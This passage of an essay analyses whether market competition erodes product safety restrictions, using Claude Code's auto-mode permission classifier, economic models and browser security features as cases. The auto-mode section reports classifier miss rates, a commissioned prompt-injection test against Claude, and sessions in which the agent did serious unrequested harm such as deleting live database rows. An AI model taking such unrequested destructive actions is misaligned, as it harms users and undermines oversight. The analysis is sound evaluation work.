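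That last possibility is the main weakness of the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, with none of their own files or projects at risk. Browser research shows how much this can matter. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox SSL warning, compared with 33% for a similar warning in ordinary use. Almost half of the laboratory participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

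In that comparison, people heeded the warning about 3.4 times as often in ordinary use. If developers also stopped dangerous commands 3.4 times as often in their own projects as the testers did in the study, they would stop about 46% of them. This adjustment is rough because the wording of the Firefox warning had changed between the studies, but it suggests that much of the gap, though not all of it, could be explained by the testers having nothing at stake.

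Anthropic also sells the classifier that did better in the comparison, and it chose a test with clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's own sample of real mistakes by the assistant, auto mode missed 17%, and in outside tests on ambiguous requests it missed more than half. People might do worse on those cases too, but a study of obvious dangers can't show how much worse. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approvals but pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the harmful actions.

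### Comparisons from real use

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that allowed this use of their data, and Anthropic's safety system had flagged all of them for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

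Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is. Long unattended runs could instead make auto mode look worse, because an agent that does more work has more chances to cause damage.

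The figures also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and the apparent advantage of auto mode would disappear. Anthropic's announcement does not give the flagging rates, so readers cannot rule this out.

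The evidence on output has a similar problem. Anthropic says that in organisations that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code project). But productive developers may have adopted it sooner, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. This is good evidence that users wait less, but it doesn't show whether the interruptions had been useful. Anthropic could randomly assign new accounts to start in manual or auto mode, then compare harm and output across all of their sessions.

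For a further test, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections on its models, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. Auto mode appears to be only part of the reason, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

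### From optional to default

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it called the existing approval prompts "purposefully conservative" and a safe default. Auto mode became the default over the following months. Some of the dates come from Anthropic's updated launch announcement. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) shows that the September version was out by the 28th.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
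|---|---|
| March 24 | Optional preview of auto mode in Claude Code on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By September 28 | Built-in starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, whatever the plan |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

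Auto mode was to become the default for enterprise customers later, and in October Anthropic said it would email their administrators before the change. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off, and individual users can return to manual approval at any time. People who had already chosen another default for Claude Code kept it, though some saw a single prompt about switching to auto mode.

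### A restriction removed or a restriction replaced

One could see the change as Anthropic removing a restriction because it was inconvenient. The product is more attractive now that most actions go ahead without a person's approval and developers can leave the assistant working overnight. A careful reviewer also has information the classifier lacks, such as which folder holds the only copy of someone's work. In March Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Wu and colleagues found such people in their survey, where 39% of careful code reviewers did not often approve any type of action without checking it.

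The argument for the opposite view is that the old restriction had largely stopped working. Suppose that 25% of sessions bypass all checks, dangerous actions are equally common in every session, and people in the other sessions stop 13.6% of them. The old restriction then stops $0.75 \times 0.136$, or about 10%, of all dangerous actions. If auto mode takes over in those other sessions and misses 17%, as it did on Anthropic's real cases, the share rises to 62%. With the adjusted human rate of 46%, the old restriction would have stopped about 35%, still much less than auto mode. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow rules while it runs, which restores checks that many users had removed.

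These calculations assume that nobody who bypassed the checks switches to auto mode. If about 60% of the sessions that bypassed checks switched, auto mode would stop more dangerous actions overall than manual approval did, even if manual reviewers had made no mistakes. But users who had made bypassing the default would not be switched automatically, and Anthropic's August announcement came too early to show how many switched.

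The evidence favours the second view for the typical user, since the classifier's lead over the testers is substantial even after a generous allowance for the artificial setting. On that view, the change did not erode safety, although it would appear on a simple list of removed restrictions. The size of the improvement is uncertain without a randomised comparison on real projects.

Anthropic could also have combined a classifier with human review. Before auto mode came out, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a colleague for review. The browser studies suggest why this could work: people paid more attention to warnings that were usually right. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a person who reviews only the actions that auto mode's classifier flags will find about one in six worth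 stopping. The Nuro engineer stopped using his tool when auto mode came out, but he still switches to manual review for work that affects other teams.

The change is most likely to harm careful reviewers who stay in auto mode for work they would once have checked themselves. Anthropic still recommends reviewing Claude's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to live systems. It also shows a notice to users whose default changes, but the notice can protect only those who read it.

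## How competition can push sellers to loosen or tighten restrictions

A developer who is tired of approving commands might complain to the seller or change her settings, and in either case the seller keeps her subscription. If she can move to a rival's coding assistant that asks less often, the seller may lose her, and this prospect creates market pressure. The monthly revenue at stake is

$$M = N\,\ell\,v$$

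where $N$ is the number of customers, $\ell$ is the share who would leave for a looser rival, and $v$ is what each customer is worth per month. If no rival is looser, $\ell$ is close to zero however annoyed the customers are.

Sellers may also loosen restrictions for reasons other than competition. A government may threaten a seller with penalties unless it lifts a restriction, though an agency that threatens to buy from a rival is acting as a large customer, which is market pressure. Users with no alternative may complain until the seller gives in, or a precise classifier may become cheap enough to replace a crude one. Competition is the cause only if the seller would not have made the same change without rivals. This is often unclear, partly because a company may have paid for the better classifier only because it was losing customers. In that case, competition loosened the restriction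 without weakening the protection it provides.

### Buyers see the cost and not the protection

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applied this to security products and illustrated it with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers notice.

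In Akerlof's example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price $p$, only owners of cars with quality below $p$ will sell, so the average quality on offer is $p/2$. A car of that quality is worth only $0.75p$ to a buyer, so no cars are sold at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

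This problem can be worse for safety restrictions than for used cars, because buyers notice the inconvenience but may not see the protection. Suppose a filter prevents $3 of harm a month to each user and costs each user $1 in inconvenience, leaving them $2 better off. If users can't see the protection and assume that all products are equally safe, the product with the filter looks $1 worse than a rival without it. The seller can then attract customers by removing the filter, even though it benefits them.

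Anderson also explains why software may be least secure while companies are still competing for a market. The more people use an operating system, the more programs other companies write for it, which attracts still more users, so an early lead is very valuable. Anderson argues that Windows 95 and 98 had so little compulsory security because it would have made writing programs for them harder. Once customers have invested in a product and its accessories, switching becomes expensive, so the seller can add restrictions with less fear that they will leave.

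Better information would not always make users want the protection. Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are rational, because following it would burden them far more than the attacks would. Advice that takes a minute a day takes about six hours a year, so someone who values her time at $20 an hour should follow it only if it prevents at least about $120 in losses a year. Users can ignore advice, but to escape a built-in restriction they have to turn it off or stop using the product. If Herley's reasoning applies to a restriction, customers who leave because of it are choosing sensibly, and a seller who removes it helps them.

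Even fully informed customers may have no selfish reason to want a restriction that protects other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Customers may likewise have no selfish reason to want filters on sexual images of real people, which protect the people depicted.

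### Customers who might leave

A seller that wants to keep as many customers as possible has most reason to please those who are close to leaving. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that monopolies can choose the wrong level of quality because prices don't reflect how much quality matters to customers who would buy anyway. Suppose a restriction makes a product worth $3 a month more to each of 900 customers who will stay regardless, and $2 a month less to each of 100 who are thinking of leaving. Removing the restriction would make customers $2,500 a month worse off overall, but it might persuade the 100 to stay.

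The same reasoning favours stricter products if cautious customers are the ones who might leave. Spence's problem also exists without competition, since a monopoly's customers can stop buying. Rivals change which customers are close to leaving, because a looser rival attracts people who dislike the restriction and a stricter one attracts people who value it.

In the model in Hua and Spier's *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (2020), some consumers benefit more from a dangerous product than others but also have more accidents. The firm designs its safety improvements for the consumer who is just undecided about buying. If the harm from accidents outweighs the extra benefit for the most accident-prone consumers, the undecided consumer is one of them, and the firm accepts liability and invests efficiently in safety. If the accident-prone consumers still gain the most overall, the undecided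 consumer rarely has an accident and won't pay much for safety, so the firm disclaims liability and invests too little.

OpenAI excludes features labeled "Elevated Risk" from its standard warranties, which resembles the disclaimer in the model. But companies often have other reasons to disclaim responsibility for early features, so the exclusion alone doesn't show that OpenAI is underinvesting in their safety.

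### Races to be first

Competition can also reduce safety before a product has any customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In a version with two teams, the leading team's level of precaution is $s$, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. Each unit of precaution reduces a team's progress by one unit. The leader is ahead by $\Delta$, so the other team can overtake it only by choosing a precaution level just below $s - \Delta$.

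Each team values a safe victory of its own at 1, a safe victory by the other team at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. By overtaking, the trailing team expects to get about $s-\Delta$. By holding back, it expects $s(1-e)$. It therefore holds back as long as

$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and the leader can't be more careful than that without losing its place. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader can afford a precaution level of 0.8. If the enmity is 1, the level falls to 0.2.

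*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. More information helps in the used-car problem because buyers learn about quality, whereas these teams learn how close their rivals are.

The entry *AI race* on the EA Forum notes that the race model applies to any technology where precautions slow development and the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. This fits the decision about when to release an AI model better than it fits the restrictions inside a finished product. People who pay for a chatbot by the month can choose again every month, so a company that launches second can usually still compete. Launching quickly can also make a product stricter, as when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that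 blocked most biology because it had not yet built a more precise one.

### One seller's decision

Suppose a seller has 100,000 customers, each worth $10 a month, and 2% of them will leave for a less restrictive rival if the seller keeps a certain restriction. Losing those 2,000 customers would cost the seller $20,000 a month. Loosening the restriction would add a 0.1% chance each month of a serious incident.

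Loosening the restriction saves the seller $20,000 a month, so the seller gains by loosening only if it would bear less than $20 million of the harm from an incident. The expected cost of loosening is $10,000 a month ($0.001 \times 10$ million) if the seller would bear $10 million of the harm, and $30,000 a month if it would bear $30 million.

The seller's decision depends on the harm it bears, which may be much less than the total harm. If an incident did $30 million of damage and the seller bore a third of it, loosening would raise the seller's profit by $10,000 a month while imposing an expected cost of $20,000 a month on other people. Whether loosening was bad overall would also depend on how much usefulness all 100,000 customers regained, which the seller's revenue doesn't measure.

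Now suppose the rival is the same size and has the same restriction, and whichever seller is looser takes 2,000 customers from the other. Each bears $10 million of the harm from its own incidents. The table shows the seller's expected monthly gain or loss compared with both sellers keeping the restriction.

| | Rival keeps the restriction | Rival loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps it | $0 | −$20,000 |
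| Seller loosens it | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Whatever the rival does, the seller is $10,000 better off if it loosens the restriction. The rival reasons the same way, so both loosen, neither gains a customer, and each loses $10,000 a month. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If each seller bore $30 million instead, loosening would leave it $10,000 worse off whatever the rival did, so both would keep the restriction, even though they were competing just as hard for the same customers.

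The example assumes the sellers know the chance of an incident. In practice they would have to guess, and a seller that guessed 0.05% would loosen its restrictions unless it expected an incident to cost it more than $40 million.

### What can make strict products pay

Reputation gives sellers a reason to stay strict. Akerlof writes that a brand name lets customers retaliate against a company whose product disappoints them, by no longer buying from it. But customers can only do this if they notice the failure and know whose product caused it. If someone's data is stolen through a chatbot and appears online a year later, they may never learn how it got out.

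The threat of losing customers may also be too small to deter the seller. If an incident drove away all 100,000 of its customers for a year, the seller would lose $12 million, less than the $20 million loss that would make keeping the restriction worthwhile. Reputation alone would deter this seller only if it expected to lose all its customers for at least 20 months. A seller with many more customers, or more profitable ones, would have more to lose from the same incident.

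*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) examines how reputation interacts with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that a product causes. When rival products become more alike, a firm earns less from a good reputation and has less reason to protect it. Adding more firms has a less predictable effect on how much liability is best, because each firm has less to gain from its reputation but also saves less by cutting back on safety. The effect of competition on safety can therefore depend on whether products become more alike or sellers become more numerous.

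Liability makes the seller bear more of the harm. In the example, it could raise the seller's share from $10 million to $30 million. Anderson compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries no doubt differed in other ways, but the lower spending makes it unlikely that American banks had less fraud simply because they bought more protection.

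More liability isn't always better, however. In Chen and Hua's model of whether competition can partly replace liability, high liability can make consumers careless. If OpenAI repaid every loss from prompt injection, for example, users would have less reason to read a confirmation prompt before approving a purchase. Chen and Hua find that partial liability, combined with firms' concern for their reputations, can motivate firms to invest in safety. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A start-up with $15 million in assets can't pay for $30 million of harm, so in the example it would still gain by loosening its restrictions.

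Insurance can help with that limit, because the insurer has the money and can charge for the risk in advance. A policy covering $30 million of harm at a 0.1% monthly chance would cost at least $30,000 a month. If the insurer charged this only to sellers that had dropped the restriction, they would pay more than the $20,000 they gained by dropping it. But the insurer has to know which sellers dropped it. If it charges everyone the same, careful sellers pay for careless ones and may stop buying insurance, leaving a riskier group behind. Akerlof uses the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance in the 1960s. Insurers can reduce the problem by inspecting what they insure, and Anderson mentions laboratories that test equipment for the insurance industry.

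Procurement rules (the conditions an organisation sets for what it buys) can turn a restriction into a selling point. If a company with 3,000 employees on the product would cancel without the restriction, the seller would lose $30,000 a month by removing it for everyone. The seller could avoid that loss by removing it only for other customers, so a strict buyer may protect only its own staff. The people who choose products may also have other priorities. Anderson says managers often buy products they know to be inferior from famous suppliers, because that is the safest way to keep their jobs if something goes wrong.

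Public test results address the used-car problem most directly, since they let buyers compare protection before they buy. How well this works depends on who pays for the test. Under the Orange Book, a US government standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, so the vendor had a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the system unsatisfactory in all of them. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) includes the harsher judgment that some schemes approved products less secure than products chosen at random.

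Even an accurate safety test helps only if buyers want the kind of safety it measures. A company could use a table of prompt injection results to choose a safer assistant, but someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate could use a table comparing image filters to find the weakest one.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

Garages that test cars for pollution have a similar conflict of interest, because their customers want to pass but other people breathe the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined all 28 million computerised emissions tests that New York State's 11,423 licensed facilities carried out on ordinary petrol vehicles between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price. They had a reason to compete by being lenient, since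 owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and those who left took their repair business with them.

Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each facility and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighbourhood and the year. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. That is a small change in an average pass rate of 93%, but because only about 7% of cars fail, it means that roughly one more car got through for every 100 that should have failed. They estimate that there were at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

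Busy areas might have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as better mechanics. Several comparisons make this less likely:

- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby facilities.
- Competition had almost no effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
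- Facilities in their first year, which needed to win customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.
- For cars built from 1996 to 2000, each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points. For newer cars, which had to meet a rule that made the test harder to manipulate, the effect was close to zero.

Even so, Bennett and colleagues say they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

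Competition made little difference for newer cars, where cheating was hard, even though their drivers wanted to pass just as much and the garages had the same rivals nearby. This suggests that product restrictions that leave a seller little discretion can withstand market pressure. The state's ordinary enforcement was not enough to stop cheating on older cars, although in 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

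Competition explains only a small part of the leniency. The 39,000 extra passes equal about 2% of all the failures recorded over the four years. Earlier studies of older exhaust tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. The comparison understates the effect of competition, because drivers can use garages more than 0.2 miles away, but it suggests that many garages would have been lenient without a rival nearby.

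This setting differs from the market for AI products because lenient tests were illegal and sellers could not compete on price. A chatbot company can respond to a looser rival by cutting its price or improving its answers, so it might keep its restrictions. It has fewer options with its free version, since the price is already zero.

Some further evidence comes from a study of carmakers, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, which found more cheating on emissions among models that faced fiercer competition. The study compared cars' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the competition each model faced, including the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead.

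### A laboratory market

Researchers can vary competition alone in a laboratory, which is hard to do in a real market. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, had participants in Switzerland act as firms and consumers who traded for real money. Firms could make a cheap product that took money from a third person outside the trade, or a more expensive one that avoided this harm.

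Many firms kept making the harmless product over repeated rounds of trading, and many consumers kept paying extra for it. This generally held when the researchers increased competition between sellers or gave consumers less information. The result is evidence against the simple claim that more competition always eliminates protection for other people. It also shows that Varian's pessimism about the $1 doesn't apply to everyone.

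But the harmful product was significantly more common when the researchers ran the market in China than in Switzerland, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others when they were outside the market. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for others than people who made a comparable choice alone. Taking part in a market may therefore weaken people's concern for others, even if adding more sellers does little to weaken it further.

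Responsible behaviour was easier in the laboratory in one respect, because a third person's loss was a definite amount of money. Users of an image generator rarely know whether its filter has protected anyone. New York's drivers also had more to gain from a lenient test than a slightly lower price, since failing could mean hundreds of dollars in repairs. The two studies are compatible if people will pay a little to prevent a harm they can see but will avoid a large bill when the harm is spread across a city.

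### How to recognise competitive erosion

To show that competition eroded a particular restriction, one needs evidence of four things:

1. A rival offered a looser product that the seller's customers could realistically use.
2. Customers moved to it, or the seller expected them to.
3. The seller then loosened its own restriction, and did so because of the rival.
4. The change lowered protection.

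Sales figures can show that customers switched sellers, but a seller may loosen a restriction before it loses any customers. The best evidence would then be internal documents, or a public statement in which the seller cites a rival's conduct as a reason. Timing alone is weak evidence that competition was the cause, because AI companies change their products so often that almost any loosening will follow some rival's release. The evidence is stronger if the seller loosened the restriction only for the customers who could leave, as New York's garages apparently did. Showing that the change reduced protection requires error rates and written rules from before and after it.

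The New York study meets most of this standard for garages as a group. The garages had rivals nearby and lost customers whose cars they failed, and those with more rivals passed more cars that should have failed. But the study compares garages with different numbers of rivals rather than following each one as new rivals open, so it can't show that any particular garage became more lenient in response. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default also falls short, because even if a looser rival prompted it, protection probably did not fall for the typical user.

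## Evidence from web browsers

If competition loosens safety restrictions, it should loosen them in web browsers. Browsers are free, so a maker cannot offset an annoying restriction by cutting the price. Users can install another browser in a few minutes and open the same websites. If a bank's login page fails in one browser but works in another, the user can see which browser caused the problem.

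Browsers are an imperfect test of whether competition loosens restrictions, because many people never replace the one that came with their device. Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and several smaller browsers also share much of their code through the open-source Chromium project, so a rival may inherit a restriction without choosing it. Still, a browser maker that annoys its users is at greater risk of losing them than Google was when it introduced two-factor login for Gmail, because people can switch browsers without giving up an email address.

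### Switching off just-in-time compilation

Most websites contain programs written in JavaScript, which the browser must translate into instructions for the computer's processor. Since 2008, browsers have sped this up with just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which turns parts of a program into fast machine code just before they are needed. The compiler relies on assumptions about the data the program will handle. If a page has added two numbers a thousand times, the compiler produces code that adds numbers quickly and assumes that more numbers will follow. If something else arrives and the browser doesn't detect it, an attacker may be able to read or change memory that the page should never reach.

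In August 2021 Microsoft began an experiment that turned off just-in-time (JIT) compilation in test versions of Edge. One reason, according to Norman (2021) in *Super Duper Secure Mode*, was that roughly 45% of the recent security flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine that Edge shares with Chrome, involved JIT, and more than half of the known real-world attacks on Chrome had used such a flaw. Another was that turning JIT off allowed other defences that do not work alongside it.

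The measured slowdown from turning JIT off depended heavily on the test. Microsoft's lab ran hundreds of tests that imitate real websites, and most showed no change. The page-loading tests that got worse slowed by about 17% on average, but scores on JavaScript benchmarks fell by as much as 58%. In Malwarebytes' *Edge's Super Duper Secure Mode benchmarked* (2021), a set of JavaScript tasks took 523 milliseconds with JIT off and 278 with it on. Norman wrote that users with JIT off "rarely notice a difference in their daily browsing", though he called this evidence anecdotal.

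These results are compatible, because running JavaScript is only part of what a browser does while a page loads. The proportional increase in loading time is

$$\Delta = j\,(k-1)$$

where $j$ is the share of loading time that the browser spends running JavaScript and $k$ is how many times longer the JavaScript takes without JIT. If $k$ is 1.88 and $j$ is 10%, the page takes about 9% longer to load, which few people would notice on a page that loads in a second. An online game may spend most of its time running JavaScript, so its players would notice at once. A benchmark made up entirely of JavaScript therefore greatly overstates the usefulness cost for someone who reads the news, but not for someone who plays games.

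Malwarebytes predicted that the public would not trade speed for security and that simply disabling JIT would not be a long-term solution. But Microsoft kept the mode as an option and added it to the standard version of Edge in November 2021, as The Record's *Microsoft silently enables Super Duper Secure Mode for Edge* reported. The mode, later renamed enhanced security mode, remains off by default, although Microsoft warns that continuing tests may turn it on for some users. The recommended setting, Balanced, turns JIT off only on unfamiliar sites. This avoids most of the slowdown, since people spend much of their time on sites they visit often, but it gives less protection if an attacker takes over one of those sites. The Strict setting applies to every site, and Microsoft considers it unsuitable for most people. In July 2026 Microsoft also listed a version with further restrictions that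 company administrators can configure (Microsoft 2026).

Other browser makers have reached a similar compromise. Apple turns JIT off on iPhones only in Lockdown Mode. Daring Fireball's *Apple Disables WebKit’s JIT in Lockdown Mode* (2024) estimates that JavaScript would run 65% to 90% slower without it. Chrome lets users switch off its most aggressive JavaScript compilers for all sites or for particular ones. It switches them off automatically for people who turn on Android's Advanced Protection, a restrictive mode for those at high risk. According to Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android*, switching off these compilers would have prevented about half of the V8 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The same post says the compilers are the reason Chrome scores highest on industry benchmarks.

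That remark suggests that competition may have mattered through public rankings, where any browser maker that turned JIT off for everyone would fall even if most of its users noticed nothing. Speed would matter to a monopolist's users too, so competition can't be the whole explanation. However, a monopolist would have less reason to care about a benchmark that exaggerates the loss. As with two-factor login before 2021, market pressure probably helped keep a protection optional without removing one that users already had.

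### Site Isolation in Chrome

A browser divides its work among processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. Until 2018, Chrome could put pages from different websites in the same process, so an advertisement from one site might share a process with the page around it. In January of that year, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which a program times the processor's behavior to work out the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. A malicious advertisement could in theory have used Spectre to steal a password from the page that contained it.

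Site Isolation gives each website its own process, which keeps other sites' data out of the memory a malicious page can reach. Google had been working on it for years before Spectre. In July 2018, Google turned it on for 99% of Chrome's desktop users and left it off for the other 1% to monitor and improve performance, according to the company's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018).

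Running more processes takes more memory. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compared equal groups of Chrome users with and without the feature for two weeks in October 2018. The table gives results for typical users, except for loading times, which come from the faster end of the range, where the percentage increase was largest.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With it |
|---|---|---|
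| Processes for displaying pages | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total memory | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page first shows something | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Site Isolation raised memory use by 9% to 13% across users. When Reis and colleagues loaded single websites in an otherwise empty browser, the increase was as high as 89%. As with JIT, an artificial test made the restriction's effect look far larger than it was in ordinary use. The increase still mattered to people with little memory to spare, and Chrome already had a reputation for using too much. A 2018 BetaNews article was headlined *Chrome's RAM usage is higher than ever as Google introduces Site Isolation*.

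Google kept Site Isolation on, and Reis and colleagues write that the team accepted the extra memory use because the attacks were severe and the alternatives had drawbacks. Browser makers had responded to Spectre by making their clocks less precise and changing their JavaScript compilers, which slowed some programs by up to 15%. With Site Isolation in place, Chrome could restore the precise clocks and undo the compiler changes. Like auto mode in Claude Code, Site Isolation replaced old restrictions rather than simply removing them.

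Firefox had looser restrictions than Chrome during this period. In May 2021, Mozilla admitted in *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) that Firefox's design fell short of its security standards, because two unrelated sites could still share a process. Mozilla began to introduce its own Site Isolation with Firefox 94 that November. Chrome had therefore carried an overhead that Firefox avoided for more than three years, and Firefox changed rather than Chrome. Apple's engineers were still fixing problems with Site Isolation in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, in early 2026, as WebKit Bugzilla's *Fix Site Isolation compatibility with Enhanced Security* (2026) shows.

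On Android phones, which are more sensitive to memory use, Chrome normally isolates a site only if the user logs in or submits a form there. It isolates every site if the user turns on Advanced Protection and the phone has at least 4 GB of memory. Google has limited the restriction where it burdens users most. That would make sense even without competitors, since running out of memory is a problem for any browser.

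### Warnings about unencrypted pages

A website can send its pages over HTTP, which is unencrypted, or HTTPS, which encrypts them and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. On an HTTP connection, someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi can read what a visitor sends or insert malicious code into the page. For years Chrome marked HTTP pages "Not Secure" in the address bar, but the label appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data, and many people overlook it.

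A stricter setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", tries HTTPS first and asks permission before it opens a page without it. Google introduced this gradually:

| Date | Who got the warnings |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Users who turned on the setting |
| June 2024 | Everyone in Incognito mode, for public sites |
| April 2026 (as planned) | More than a billion users who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing |
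| October 2026 | All users by default, for public sites |

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced the last two steps in October 2025. Google kept to the plan, and *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on October 21, 2026 that the warnings were on for everyone.

The timing of Chrome's warnings about pages without HTTPS depended on how many websites had already switched to it. In 2015, only 30% to 45% of the pages that people opened in Chrome used HTTPS, so a warning before each of the others would have made the browser unbearable. The share reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Even then, roughly one page in 50 would trigger a warning, or about ten a week for someone who opens 500 pages.

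Google reduced the number of warnings in several ways. Chrome warns about a site on the first visit and does not repeat the warning unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. It also exempts addresses on local networks, such as a home router's settings page, because they cannot easily get the certificate that HTTPS requires and an attacker can reach them only from the same network. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic, many of which needed to make only a small change. Over the same period, it tested the default on a small percentage of users, and the median user saw less than one warning a week.

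According to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026), almost 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week after the wider launch, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Most of the interrupted visits were probably harmless, because the warning appears when an attack is possible, whether or not one is under way. Because the warnings are rare, people should be less likely to dismiss them out of habit.

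Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) noted that other browsers already had similar settings. But Google says Chrome is the first to turn the warnings on for all its users, and it hopes others will follow. Anyone annoyed by the warnings can switch to a browser that doesn't show them by default, but turning them off in Chrome's settings is easier, and Google doesn't lose the user.

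Chrome's size probably made this step safer for Google than for a small rival. If a browser with 2% of the market warns people away from a shop's website, the shop loses few customers and may do nothing, so the browser's users keep seeing the warning. When Chrome does it, the shop has a strong reason to switch to HTTPS, which removes the warning. A dominant browser can therefore shift much of the burden of a restriction from its users to websites.

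Google will do so again from March 15, 2027, when Chrome starts showing a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an older type of cryptographic key. The change is part of Google's preparations for attacks by future quantum computers. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) asks website operators to replace those certificates before then. The makers of most other major browsers have announced support for the new kind of certificate that Google wants websites to adopt eventually.

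### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, for instance to remember that a user has logged in. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the one whose site the user is visiting. An advertising company with code on both a newspaper's site and a clinic's can use its cookie to recognise the same browser on both and record what the user reads.

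Safari and Firefox block third-party cookies. In January 2020 Google said that Chrome would phase them out within two years and that it would develop replacements for advertisers, called the Privacy Sandbox. It postponed the change several times. In 2024 it proposed a prompt that would let users choose instead, and in April 2025 it dropped the prompt as well, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*. Google has since announced the retirement of many of the replacement tools.

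Users would have lost little without third-party cookies. *Browsing without Third-Party Cookies* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,000 leading websites with and without the cookies and found no substantial difference in layout, text or images. The study does not rule out every problem, because a page can look right and still fail when someone tries to log in through another company's account. But people have used Safari for years without these cookies, which suggests that the remaining problems are manageable.

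Publishers and advertisers would have lost more, although estimates vary widely. In a 2019 experiment by Google, publishers' revenue fell by 52% without third-party cookies. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) reports two other studies, which estimated that the price of an advertisement fell by 18% and 8%. Apple and Mozilla earn much less from such advertising than Google does, so they could block the cookies at little cost to themselves.

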